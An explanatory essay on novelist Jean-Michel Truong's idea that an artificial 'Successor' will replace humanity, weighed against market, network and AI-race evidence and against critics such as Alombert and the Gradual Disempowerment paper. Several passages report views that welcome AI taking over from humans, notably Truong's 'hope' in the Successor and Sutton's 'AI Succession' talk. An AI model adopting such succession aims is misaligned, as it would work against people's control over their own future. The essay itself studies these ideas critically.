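# Jean-Michel Truong on globalization, networks and capitalism as incubators of artificial intelligence

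## Who is Jean-Michel Truong, and what does he mean by the Successor?

Jean-Michel Truong, a French novelist and essayist born in 1950, argues that an artificial form of life, which he calls the Successor, will take humanity's place. He explored the idea in the science-fiction novel *Le Successeur de pierre* (1999) and argued for it directly in the essay *Totalement inhumaine* ("Totally inhuman", 2001). In his account, the internet, global markets and the networking of human minds act as the Successor's incubator, supplying the conditions for it to grow whether or not anyone intends it to, and people serve that growth without sharing the Successor's goals.

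Jean-Michel Truong's legal name is Xuân Truong Ngoc, Jean-Michel Charles, and he was born in Wasselonne, a small town in Alsace, according to Author Wars' *Jean-Michel Truong*, an entry in an online bibliography. He studied in nearby Strasbourg, at Université Louis Pasteur and Université Marc Bloch, and is a writer and lecturer, according to LibraryThing's reader-edited *Jean-Michel Truong* page. Lambert (2009) is a better source on his background in artificial intelligence. *La version française de l'imaginaire posthumain*, Lambert's survey of French fiction about what might come after humanity, describes Truong as a specialist in artificial intelligence and the only scientist among the novelists in this movement. But it doesn't name an employer, a laboratory or any system he worked on, so it is weak support for treating his forecasts as expert testimony.

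Truong wrote about manufactured beings a decade before the Successor. In *Reproduction interdite* (1989), as Lambert summarises it, a factory in Alsace produces human clones, Truong draws an explicit parallel with the concentration camps, and the story ends with the systematic slaughter of every clone. The Paris publisher Denoël later published *Le Successeur de pierre*. Author Wars' *Le successeur de pierre* entry records a 542-page first edition with a legal deposit of April 1999. The novel won the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire, a French award for speculative fiction, in the category for French-language novels. Gallimard was still printing it in paperback in 2012, according to the catalogue entry in Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense's *Le successeur de pierre*. The essay came out in 2001 from the imprint Les empêcheurs de penser en rond.

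### The definition

On page 51 of the essay, Truong uses the name Successor for a new form of life that might "take over from man as the dwelling place of consciousness". He commits himself to less here than a reader might expect.

"Might" translates *susceptible de*, which expresses a capacity or a liability. Truong is defining a candidate for the succession, and someone could accept the definition while doubting that any succession will happen. "Form of life" names a kind, as "the horse" does, and a kind can have one member or billions. So the definition leaves open whether the Successor is one being or a population, despite the singular noun and capital letter. It also leaves open whether the Successor already exists. Lambert writes of a domination still to come, but a form of life can exist long before it dominates anything, as mammals did when they lived alongside the dinosaurs for more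 than a hundred million years.

Truong is clearer about what the Successor would inherit, which is consciousness. His word for the dwelling place is *habitacle*, which in everyday French means the cabin of a car or the cockpit of an aircraft. In this picture, consciousness is something like a passenger, and the human species is the vehicle it currently rides in. Truong doesn't mention genes, wealth, culture or power over the planet in the sentence, though any of these might pass to the Successor as well.

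Truong also doesn't say what the Successor is made of. The novel's title hints at silicon, since *pierre* means stone and the silicon in computer chips comes from quartz. But the title is weak evidence because it is also a pun on the pope, the successor of Saint Peter (*Pierre* in French). Lambert prints it with a capital P.

Lambert presents Truong as the dark prophet of the Singularity, the point at which a world of machines under the command of artificial intelligence would grow powerful enough to overtake the human world and succeed it. Lambert credits the term to the American writer Vernor Vinge, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took it up. The comparison helps place Truong among better-known authors, but it conflates two ideas. The Singularity is an event that depends on machines' intelligence and power, while Truong defines the Successor as a living thing that carries on consciousness.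 A machine that could outthink every human on every subject but had no experience of anything could bring about the Singularity, yet it would not be the Successor. An artificial creature no cleverer than a dog could qualify if it were conscious and carried consciousness on after humanity. This makes Truong's claim harder to check than Kurzweil's, because researchers can measure what a machine is able to do but have no agreed test for whether it is conscious.

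The same wording distinguishes the Successor from a superintelligent computer and from a robot. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, two years before the novel came out. Nobody took it to be alive or conscious, and extending its skill to every other subject would have made it superintelligent without making it either of those things. A robot is a machine with a body that acts on its surroundings. Truong's wording doesn't require a body of any particular shape, so a form of life made up of programs spread over many machines would also fit. A conscious robot or computer could still belong to the Successor, as a single animal belongs to a species.

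The enhanced human is further from Truong's Successor. Transhumanism aims to improve people, and Herbrechter (2025), in *Qui était l'humain?*, describes it as a "philosophy" (the quotation marks are his) that seeks to augment the human until it is immortal or nearly so. He warns against confusing it with posthumanism, which questions the human-centred view itself. An enhanced human still continues the human line. Other French novelists of the period stayed close to that idea. Lambert describes how Michel Houellebecq, in *La possibilité d'une île*, imagines cloned descendants of present-day people, modified so that they hardly need to eat or reproduce. Truong's Successor takes over from humans instead of continuing their line, and he calls its figure totally inhuman.

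That last phrase comes from the closing pages of the essay, where Truong writes of the "disintegration of humanity". He compares what is coming to the collisions physicists use to break particles open and learn what matter is. He writes that the shock and the "abominations" after it will expose the ultimate nature of human matter and so justify "the immense hope placed in the totally inhuman figure of the Successor". The feminine adjective in the book's title can agree with *figure*, which is a feminine noun in French.

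Lambert reads this ending as a grand moment of anti-humanist pessimism. It is pessimistic about people, but Truong attaches the word "hope" to the Successor. The slaughtered clones of *Reproduction interdite* may help explain why. If humans do that to the beings they make, an heir with nothing human in it could seem welcome. This link between the two books is an inference, since Truong does not draw it in the lines quoted. The historian of science Dominique Lecourt, whom Lambert cites, sorts writing about the posthuman into catastrophists and prophets of technology, and traces both camps to a single religious source that gives technology a mission of salvation. Truong is hard to place in either camp because he expects catastrophe for humanity and puts his faith in what comes after it. His view fits Lecourt's point about the religious source better than it fits the division into two camps.

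### Emergence and selection

The general ideas of emergence and selection help explain how a form of life could come about without anyone setting out to make it. Neither word occurs in the lines Lambert quotes from the essay, so applying them to the Successor is a reconstruction of Truong's thinking.

Emergence occurs when a system of many interacting parts behaves in a way that no single part plans or contains. A traffic jam on an open road is an example. One driver gets too close to the car in front and brakes lightly. The driver behind reacts a moment late and has to brake slightly harder, as does the next, until a car further back stops. In an experiment published in 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 drivers follow one another around a 230-metre circular track at about 30 kilometres an hour. A jam formed even though nothing blocked the track, and it travelled backwards at roughly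 20 kilometres an hour. It persisted as cars left at the front and joined at the back, though no driver wanted it and no single car contained it.

A jam is not alive, however, and leaves no descendants to inherit its traits. Selection needs copies that differ from one another. Variants that spread or survive better then become more common, without anyone choosing the outcome. A mown lawn is an example. The mower cuts tall plants before they can set seed but passes over daisies, whose leaves lie flat against the soil. If a lawn starts with one flat plant for every hundred tall ones, and flat plants leave 10 per cent more offspring each year, the ratio of flat to tall plants after *n* years is 1.1ⁿ/100. It reaches one to one in the forty-ninth year. Mowing favours the daisies even if the gardener hates them, and regular mowing helps them more.

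Emergence and selection are easy to confuse because both produce results that nobody designed. Emergence explains how a whole can behave unlike its parts, and it can happen in an afternoon, while selection takes generations and explains why some things persist and multiply while others vanish. A claim that something new will appear on a network needs only emergence. But Truong's claim is about a form of life, which in the ordinary biological sense also requires selection.

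### The novel, and what Truong asserts

In a 2017 article in the journal *Iris*, Tony Thorström studies how Truong's novel *Le Successeur de pierre* intertwines information and communication technologies with the processes through which the posthuman takes material form and becomes able to act. He draws on what the theorists Félix Guattari, Mark B. N. Hansen and Brian Rotman say about the multiple potentialities of human beings. He concludes that the novel invites readers to replace a human-centred, dualist view of the body and identity with an "ontology of emergence".

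An ontology is an account of what exists. In an ontology of emergence, a body, a mind or a person forms out of relations among many parts, as a traffic jam forms out of cars, and those parts can include tools and networks. A dualist ontology instead treats mind and body as two separate sorts of thing, and a human-centred one treats the human being as a finished unit by which everything else is measured. An ontology of emergence does not start from finished units. If people formed out of relations among parts, then a mind that formed partly or wholly out of machines would be unusual but consistent with the same account.

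Thorström's reading of the novel is hard to reconcile with the definition in the essay. If consciousness has a dwelling place, and can pass from a human one to an artificial one, then consciousness is distinct from what houses it. This is close to the dualism that Thorström thinks the novel leaves behind. Perhaps *habitacle* is only a figure of speech for wherever consciousness happens. Then the two books agree, and consciousness ends in humans and arises in the Successor without anything passing between them. Or perhaps Truong means the image seriously, and something that was in us carries on. The difference matters to anyone who wants to share his hope, because in the first case the Successor takes our place but inherits nothing from us.

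Thorström's argument concerns a work of fiction, and Truong does not necessarily believe everything the novel depicts. Lambert counts it among several French novels of the posthuman that dwell on wars between civilisations set off by a conquering Islam, as though their authors were turning the political scientist Samuel Huntington's thesis of a clash of civilisations into stories. In the passages Lambert quotes from the essay, Truong himself asserts only the definition of the Successor, the disintegration of humanity and the hope, and he does not forecast such a war. Lambert calls the novel a fictional version of the essay's idea, but the novel appeared about two years earlier, so Truong had imagined the Successor in a story before he argued for it.

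The story still has some intellectual value. Lambert quotes the scholar Marina Maestrutti, who compares science fiction to a thought experiment that follows a scientific logic without anyone carrying the experiment out. A novel of this sort can show that a chain of events is coherent, but the novelist simply assumes the starting premise, which an essayist has to defend.

Truong wrote both books when many people expected the internet and the market to do the world a great deal of good. The Nasdaq index of American technology shares rose from under 1,000 points at the start of 1995 to more than 5,000 in March 2000, eleven months after the novel came out, and was falling steeply by the time of the essay. Enthusiasm reached well beyond investors. Project Gutenberg's *Entretiens (1998-2001)*, a collection of French-language interviews about the internet, includes a legal archivist, a university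 head of hypermedia and a Montreal novelist who used the network for research, communication and as an opening onto the world. People who agree to such interviews are likely to be keen already, so the collection is only slight evidence of the general mood. Some went much further. They saw human beings as centres that produce and transform information, and held that people reach their full potential only when connected to as many other such centres as possible. In 1996 the American writer John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace "the new home of Mind". The phrase is close to Truong's dwelling place of consciousness, but Barlow expected the minds in it to be human.

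## How are markets and networks supposed to produce the Successor?

Truong's incubator has three parts. The internet gives artificial intelligence somewhere to live and spread, global markets supply money and competitive pressure, and connected human minds supply knowledge. In the passages of the essay that Lambert quotes, Truong describes the Successor and the end of humanity but not the steps that lead to them, so the sequence below is a reconstruction from the three parts and the definition.

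As people move their letters, encyclopaedias, quarrels and program code onto a shared network, they leave a record that machines can copy. Thinking and remembering spread across many people and machines that exchange information (networked cognition), so a program in Osaka can use what someone in Lyon worked out a second earlier. Market competition funds the machines that learn from this record. In a global market, a company that uses software for work its competitors give to staff can undercut them wherever they are. Those competitors then have to buy software too, and the money goes to whoever builds it. The network carries each improved program to new customers at almost no cost, and they add to the record as they use it.

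In Truong's account, the Successor depends on markets, connected minds and the network together. Markets provide buyers with money to spend, and without them the system would only be a large store of knowledge. Connected minds give the machines something to learn from, and the network lets programs spread beyond the place where they were written.

The sequence explains why software would keep improving, but not why it would become the Successor, which Truong defines as a form of life that houses consciousness. Markets reward programs that customers will pay for. No customer needs an accounting program to be conscious, and most would be alarmed if it began to copy itself. In the quoted passages, Truong asserts that commercial improvement would lead to the Successor anyway, but he doesn't give a reason. He also gives no reason why the new form of life would replace humanity instead of living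 alongside it.

### An illustration with two insurers

To illustrate the market's part, suppose two insurers each handle a million claims a year, and each claim costs €20 in staff time. The first insurer buys a system that settles 60 per cent of its claims for €6 each. It pays the developer €3.6 million and spends €8 million on staff for the remaining claims, which cuts its annual bill from €20 million to €11.6 million. It lowers its premiums, and customers begin to leave the second insurer. The second insurer's managers may think the system treats claimants badly, but their costs are €8.4 million higher than their rival's, so they buy it as well.

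The developer now earns €7.2 million a year. It spends a quarter of that on research and produces a version that settles 80 per cent of claims. Both insurers take the new version for the same reason as before, and the developer's income rises to €9.6 million. Neither insurer now has an advantage over the other, and neither can afford to go back. Policyholders and the developer have most of the gains.

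The cycle can fail at several points. The second insurer might keep its customers by advertising that a person reads every claim. The developer's owners might take the research money as dividends, or a run of wrongly refused claims might cost more than the system saves.

Something close to the illustration happened among AI companies. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Google later built a chatbot, LaMDA, and had kept it from the general public for more than a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than ten weeks later, on 6 February 2023, Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard. This is good evidence of competitive pressure, though one episode can't establish that restraint always fails.

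### Money, chips and text

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) measured how much computing power developers had used to train notable AI systems. Before 2010, the amount doubled about every twenty months, roughly in step with improvements in chips. After that, it doubled about every six months, which multiplies it 64-fold in three years. Better chips alone can't explain the faster pace, so developers must have been spending much more on each system. A self-feeding cycle would produce this kind of growth, but so could a burst of enthusiasm among investors.

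In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The insurers in the illustration paid for better systems out of their savings, but OpenAI's customers were paying it only a small fraction of what Stargate would cost, so the plan relied on growth and investors to make up the difference. This fits Truong's idea of markets as a source of money fairly well, because financial markets can fund machines long before anyone has shown that they are worth the money.

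It also makes the cycle fragile, since investors can change their minds. Truong saw this happen around the time of the essay, when technology shares collapsed and several of the companies that had laid fibre-optic cable across continents and oceans went bankrupt. The cable remained, and later companies used it at low cost. A crash in AI investment could leave data centres behind in the same way, although chips become outdated much faster than cable.

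The best evidence for Truong's account is the way language models acquire knowledge. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues, reports that about 60 per cent of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3, an ancestor of today's chatbots, was text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Another 22 per cent came from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, and the rest came from Wikipedia and collections of books. OpenAI had devised the Reddit method for an earlier model, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users. People who voted for a link because it was funny or useful were helping to select training text, years before most of them had heard of language models.

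AI training now relies less on human text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by practising on problems with checkable answers, without worked human solutions to imitate. Progress of this kind depends more on computing power than on what people write. But DeepSeek built R1-Zero on a base model that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so it still relied on connected minds. Truong's third factor may therefore matter most at the beginning.

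### Companies built the leading models on purpose

The internet has turned out to be poorly suited to hosting advanced AI. Programs could already spread across it when Truong's essay came out in 2001. That July, the Code Red worm copied itself onto more than 359,000 computers in under fourteen hours, without anyone opening an attachment. But Code Red was tiny and had almost no intelligence. R1-Zero's base model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about forty ordinary laptops. Spreading a model over many home computers is possible but slow. Alexander Borzunov and colleagues, in *Petals* (2022), ran a model of 176 billion parameters across volunteers' machines and got about one token a second.

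The strongest models therefore run in data centres, where thousands of chips sit close together on very fast connections. A few companies own or rent these buildings, decide what to train, and guard the results. The internet serves more as a way for customers to reach the models than as a habitat for them.

Truong's picture fits openly released models better. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download. By the middle of March a group at Stanford had spent less than $600 adapting the smallest version to follow instructions, and hobbyists were running it on laptops. Developers have since produced thousands of variants of open models, and people copy the ones they like and ignore the others. That is a kind of selection, but the models depend on people to copy them, much as crop varieties depend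 on farmers to plant them.

The leading models, such as GPT-3, are a bigger problem for Truong because people built them deliberately. OpenAI's charter of 2018 commits the company to work towards "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so some of the people involved had something rather like a superintelligent machine in mind from the start. This doesn't refute Truong, since an incubator can work with or without anyone's intention. But if a small group wanted such a machine, raised the money and hired the engineers, their decisions account for much of what happened, and the incubator explains less of it.

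Truong could answer that planned parts can add up to an unplanned whole, as they do in a traffic jam. OpenAI planned ChatGPT, but not Google's response or the spending race that followed. Even a single model can develop abilities that nobody intended. GPT-3's developers trained it only to predict the next token, and found that it could translate sentences or do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

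The novel allows for this mixed origin. The full title of Tony Thorström's article on it, as listed by UGA Éditions in the contents of the journal issue, includes the phrase "redistribution d'agentivité", a redistribution of the capacity to act. On that view, people and their technologies produce the Successor together, so it has no single author, human or machine. The idea fits the race between companies better than it fits individual models, whose makers can name the team, the budget and the date training began.

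### Do rivalry and export controls count against him?

Truong's argument involves globalization, but the world's two leading AI powers have spent years reducing their economic ties. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it has revised the rules several times since. AI kept advancing in both countries, though it should have slowed noticeably if an integrated world market were essential to the incubator. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1-Zero on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed with slower connections to comply with the first set of rules. By late 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese, some months behind the strongest American ones.

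So free trade between the two countries was less important than a simple version of Truong's argument requires. Competition mattered more, and it doesn't need a shared market. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon with hardly any trade between them. Rivalry between states may even be a stronger motive than rivalry between firms, because a firm that falls behind can sell itself to the winner, while a government that fears for its security can't.

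The rivalry does not show that AI can do without globalization, however. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. South Korean firms supply much of the memory. Export controls have force because so few countries can make the essential parts. AI advanced while most of this supply network stayed intact, and nobody has tested what would happen if it broke. The evidence favours a narrower claim than Truong's: competition drives AI, and a global supply chain makes it possible at the current scale, but the competitors need not belong to one open market.

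### Pierre Lévy's happier network

The philosopher Pierre Lévy expected the same connection of minds to make people more intelligent. *L'Intelligence collective* (1994) starts from the observation that nobody knows everything and everybody knows something. Lévy hoped that networks would bring these scattered skills together in real time, and the basis and purpose of his project was for people to recognize and enrich one another. He and Michel Authier had already devised a practical version called "knowledge trees". Members of a community each declare what they know, and software maps their skills as a tree, with widely shared ones in the trunk and rare ones in the leaves. Someone without a diploma could discover that others needed a skill they had.

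Lévy and Truong disagree about who ends up with the knowledge, and Wikipedia makes it hard to choose between them. Volunteers write it for other people, much as Lévy hoped, but OpenAI also used it to train GPT-3. People can still read an article after OpenAI copies it, so the same article can strengthen human thought and help train a machine.

Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on the site fell by about 25 per cent relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Programmers were apparently taking their questions to ChatGPT instead, where nobody else could read the answers. This is a problem for Lévy, whose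 collective intelligence depends on people sharing what they know. It also complicates Truong's account, because an incubator that discourages people from writing reduces one of its own inputs. Developers can replace some of that writing with private conversations and machine-generated practice problems, but then connected minds matter less to the process than Truong supposed.

### Is the process inevitable?

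In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that AI can transform society, as electricity and the internet did. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability, and they expect those effects to take decades. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the idea that it is an agent in determining its future.

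If their argument holds for the insurers, a better system is less likely to lead to another round of spending. An insurer gains little from new software until it has rewritten its procedures, retrained its staff and satisfied its regulator. Suppose each euro that customers spend on AI leads to *g* euros of spending in the next round. If *g* is 0.8, one euro leads to 80 cents, then 64, and the total never passes €5. If *g* is 1.1, spending per round more than doubles in eight rounds and keeps growing. Truong's argument requires *g* to stay above one for a long time, and slow organizations lower it. Investors can make up the shortfall for a while, as they are doing now, but they eventually expect revenue from customers.

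Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into test scores. Passing a bar exam shows that a model has a lot of legal knowledge, but a lawyer's daily work is different and harder to measure. This warning matters more for the Successor than for most forecasts about AI, because a form of life has to keep itself going in open-ended circumstances that nobody set as a test.

Truong could best reply that slow organizations don't have to change, because faster ones can replace them. A new insurer that builds its whole business around the software has no old procedures to rewrite. Electricity is a precedent. American power stations began selling current in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not drive half the machinery in the country's factories until about 1920, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factories laid out around steam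 engines and long drive shafts caused much of the delay, but electricity still replaced steam.

That reply is a better argument for the spread of AI than for the arrival of the Successor. During those same decades, American states set up commissions to regulate power companies, and insurers and engineers wrote the first electrical safety codes. Electricity reached nearly every factory, but people helped set the rules for its use, and it remained a tool. A slow transition would give people the same opportunity to set rules for AI, if they are able and willing to take it.

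## In what sense do people serve a system whose goals are not theirs?

The people who could set rules for AI are also its engineers, investors, customers and regulators, and in Truong's account they are already helping the Successor develop. But in the passages Lambert quotes from the essay, Truong doesn't say what these people think they are doing, and he doesn't separate elites from everyone else. He writes about "human matter" in general, much as a physicist writes about protons in a collider, which don't choose to collide and have no rank among themselves.

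Truong still holds people responsible, however. The "abominations" he foresees can reveal what people are like only if people commit at least some of them. He also writes that the abominations will justify hope in the Successor "by contrast", so in that passage the Successor looks good partly because humans look so bad.

Truong's 1989 clone novel, *Reproduction interdite*, shows more fully how people work inside a system. As Lambert notes, cloning in the novel is a legal industry, whereas in *Babylon Babies*, by Truong's contemporary Maurice Dantec, a Russian criminal organisation does it in secret. A legal factory needs accountants, drivers and maintenance staff, and most of them could do their jobs without wishing the clones any harm. The story still ends with the slaughter of every clone. But a factory also has owners, and somebody has to give the order, so some people could be much more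 to blame than others.

Dantec was more explicit than Truong about people's part in their own replacement. In autumn 1999 he wrote that humanity was living through its twilight "without any of us really wanting it", except perhaps a few strangely enlightened minds like his own. He also warned of "voluntary servitude", a phrase made famous by the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie. La Boétie's tyrant relies on five or six favourites, who keep six hundred people under them, who keep six thousand more, and all of them benefit. Elites in this scheme serve like everyone else, but for greater rewards. La Boétie's remedy was for people to stop serving, because a tyrant has no strength except what his subjects lend him. This remedy is harder to apply to Truong's incubator, because a clerk who refuses to use the new software has no tyrant to withdraw support from.

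### The argument in four steps

The claim that people serve the system can be reconstructed as follows. The steps are not Truong's own wording.

1. People act for their own reasons.
2. Markets and networks combine those acts in such a way that whatever helps the system grow tends to survive.
3. A system of this kind has goals.
4. Those goals are not human goals.

It follows that people serve a system whose goals are not theirs, but only in a weak sense: they act, knowingly or not, in ways that help a larger system persist and grow. A honeybee serves an orchard this way when it comes for nectar and carries pollen from tree to tree, though it has no interest in apples. The argument does not support the stronger claim that people serve as a butler does, taking orders and knowing whose they are.

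The claim that people act for their own reasons is the easiest to accept. An electrician who wires a data centre wants to be paid, a pension fund wants a return, and a student wants to finish an essay. Even people who fear the outcome find reasons to contribute. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter that asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, and called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The same month, he incorporated an AI company, xAI.

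A few contributors want AI to take over from humans. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward), argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for the succession and not fear it. Truong also places his hope in the Successor, so he is an exception to his own account. These exceptions don't undermine the argument as long as the process would continue without them. It probably would, but their small number makes this seem more certain than it is, because one founder who wants AI to take over can have more influence than a thousand electricians.

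### Markets reward profit, and somebody decides

The step about markets is weaker. A company keeps a practice because it is profitable, and profitable practices don't always help AI grow. The programmers who took their questions from Stack Overflow to ChatGPT saved time, but they also deprived future models of public answers to learn from. Markets promote the growth of AI only where that growth is profitable. It often has been in recent years, because better models win customers, but there is no guarantee that it always will be.

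A more serious objection is that talk of "the system" hides the people who run it. The philosopher Anne Alombert makes this objection to talk of intelligent machines in general in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), an essay for the online review *La Vie des idées*. She doesn't address Truong, but her targets include Kurzweil and the open letter that Musk signed. She thinks that no digital mind is on its way and that people instead face a new industrial revolution, which automates mental work as earlier ones automated manual work.

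Alombert takes the objection from two earlier French philosophers. In 1958 Gilbert Simondon criticised a "mythical representation of the robot", which attributes a soul and a separate existence to machines even though people design, build and use them. Georges Canguilhem, who supervised Simondon's thesis on technical objects, accepted in a 1980 lecture that scientists had legitimately compared brains with computers to look for ideas. Advertisers then took up phrases such as "conscious machine" and "artificial brain", and the effect, he said, was to "conceal the presence of decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine".

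Facebook's news feed illustrates what Canguilhem meant. From 2017 its ranking software counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes, as Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021). Posts that made people angry therefore spread further, though spreading anger was not the company's aim. Facebook's own data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before. Employees had chosen the weight and were able to change it, even though people could blame "the algorithm" for the anger.

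A defender of Truong can reply that Facebook gave up something that turned out to cost it nothing, and that refusing is harder when it is expensive. In the earlier illustration, the second insurer's managers are responsible for deciding to buy the claims system. But they faced costs €8.4 million higher than their rival's, so kinder managers in the same position would probably have bought it too. Even when we can name the people who decide, a company that refuses alone is at a disadvantage against its competitors.

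The size of the penalty depends on the market. Alombert describes the big digital companies as near-monopolies, and a company with few rivals can act on its scruples at less risk than one with many. Her examples of better choices come from organisations that face less commercial pressure. Wikipedia's volunteers check one another's work under public rules. On Tournesol, a platform run by an association, people judge which videos are useful to the public, and a recommendation algorithm uses their judgements instead of viewing figures. These examples show that someone can build a network on different principles, but not that a company could adopt those principles and keep its customers, and Tournesol is far smaller than YouTube. The objection is therefore stronger against established platforms than against AI developers, whose rivals can overtake them in months.

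Alombert also gives service a more everyday meaning. She says that ChatGPT's users become passive consumers who enter requests and receive answers, but cannot understand or change how the answers are produced. She fears that they will lose practice in expressing themselves, as the Egyptian king in Plato's *Phaedrus* feared that writing would weaken memory. People could serve a system in this way, by gradually handing over their abilities, even if this never led to a Successor.

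### Purposes and system goals

A system goal, unlike a conscious purpose, is an outcome that a system's workings regularly favour, whether or not anyone has it in mind. This definition is too broad as it stands, because dense traffic regularly produces jams, and it would be odd to call a jam the traffic's goal.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel discussed a stricter test in *Teleology Revisited* (1977). A goal-directed process has plasticity, the ability to reach the same result by different routes, and persistence, the ability to make up for disturbances. A house with a thermostat passes the test because, if someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer and the temperature recovers. Traffic fails because a jam dissolves if every driver leaves a longer gap, and nothing in the traffic acts to bring it back.

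AI development passes this test fairly well. When the United States restricted chip sales, DeepSeek trained a strong model on slower chips. Models that had learned from human text later improved by practising on problems with checkable answers. But there have also been long interruptions. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on AI research, and the British government cut the field's funding. Large-scale support returned only in 1983, when the government launched the Alvey programme in response to a Japanese plan for a new generation of computers.

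In all these cases, people deliberately compensated. DeepSeek's engineers wanted a good model, and British ministers wanted to keep up with Japan. The growth of AI can be a system goal because it happens to satisfy many people's purposes, and this requires no further mind above them.

Truong's argument depends only on a system goal, not a conscious purpose. If a conscious purpose were required, something would already have to be planning the Successor's arrival. The obvious candidate is the Successor itself, but it would then have to exist before the process that produces it.

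Rescued in this way, the argument shows at most that people serve the growth of AI, not that they serve the Successor, because someone could spend an entire career helping AI grow without bringing a conscious machine any closer.

### When growth no longer needs people

Calling a goal "not human" could mean that nobody holds it, or that it conflicts with what people need. A goal that nobody holds need not harm anyone. English lost most of its case endings without anyone intending it, for example, and its speakers are no worse off. Truong's conclusion is alarming only if growth conflicts with human interests and regularly overrides them.

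In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a coup or a sudden leap in AI's abilities. These systems serve people reasonably well, partly because people have some direct control over them through voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, since companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, companies and governments will depend less on people and lose much of their reason to keep them healthy, educated and content.

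Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them. Companies that owe little to their workers can also spend their profits on lobbying, and the laws they obtain make it harder for voters to correct the economy. Building AI systems that do what their owners want would not be enough to prevent this, because the owners are under competitive pressure too.

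Retired people are a partial counterexample. France has about 17 million of them, most of whom no longer work, yet they have considerable political power, and governments take a political risk when they cut pensions. Votes and legal rights can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. But French pensions come largely from workers' contributions, and the state that pays them still depends on human officials and police. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a situation in which almost nobody is needed, and no country has tested whether votes would still protect people then.

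Like Truong, Kulveit and colleagues describe people who give up control for reasons of their own, and neither account requires a villain. *Gradual Disempowerment* omits what is most distinctive in Truong. Its argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious, being alive or forming a single successor, and it treats the outcome as a catastrophe to prevent, where Truong sees grounds for hope. Its claim is easier to check because researchers can measure the share of national income that goes to wages, or of tax revenue that comes from workers, without settling whether any machine has experiences.

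The comparison also shifts the worry from serving the system to no longer being needed by it. If honeybees stop visiting an orchard, the farmer loses apples, unless the farmer has found another way to pollinate the trees. Similarly, people can bargain with a system while it needs them, as workers do when they strike. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about what comes after that, when the system would carry on even if people withdrew their help.

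### What happens when one company refuses

Suppose one of the leading AI companies delays training its next model by six weeks to work on security, while its rivals carry on. If the closest rival is three days behind in reaching some dangerous capability, that rival gets there first, and the delay postpones the capability by only three days.

The six-week delay postpones the date that matters by about three days, or 7 per cent of its length. The gap between the first two companies limits the gain, so in this example a six-month delay would also gain no more than three days. A company far ahead of its rivals could gain much more time.

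In a close race, then, one company can do little alone to slow the whole process. It doesn't follow that competition would punish the company for trying. To test that, one would have to find out whether companies that held back a model lost customers, staff or investors as a result. Canguilhem's point also still holds, since identifiable people would decide to delay and could decide otherwise. Six weeks of security work may be worthwhile even if the dangerous capability arrives almost as soon, because the date is only one part of the risk.

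One company's delay gains only three days, largely because the others keep going. If all five stopped for six weeks, the postponement could be much closer to six weeks than to 15 days (five times three), though smaller-scale research would still make up some of the time.

Companies would find it hard to agree to this by themselves. Suppose two laboratories each earn 10 if both race and 12 if both pause, because a joint pause makes a costly accident less likely. If only one pauses, it earns 2 and its rival earns 15. Each laboratory then earns more by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer the joint pause. A fine of more than 3 for racing would remove the gain from breaking a joint pause, since 15 minus the fine is less than 12. With a fine of more than 8, a laboratory would earn more by pausing even if its rival raced, since 10 minus the fine is less than 2.

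Governments have done something similar with another profitable technology. DuPont, the largest maker of the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, fought regulation for years before backing international limits in 1986. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted DuPont's competitors too, and limited trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join. But DuPont could expect to sell substitutes, while an AI laboratory that gives up a more powerful model may have nothing comparable to sell. Inspectors enforcing limits on AI would also need a way to tell a forbidden training run from the ordinary work of a data centre.
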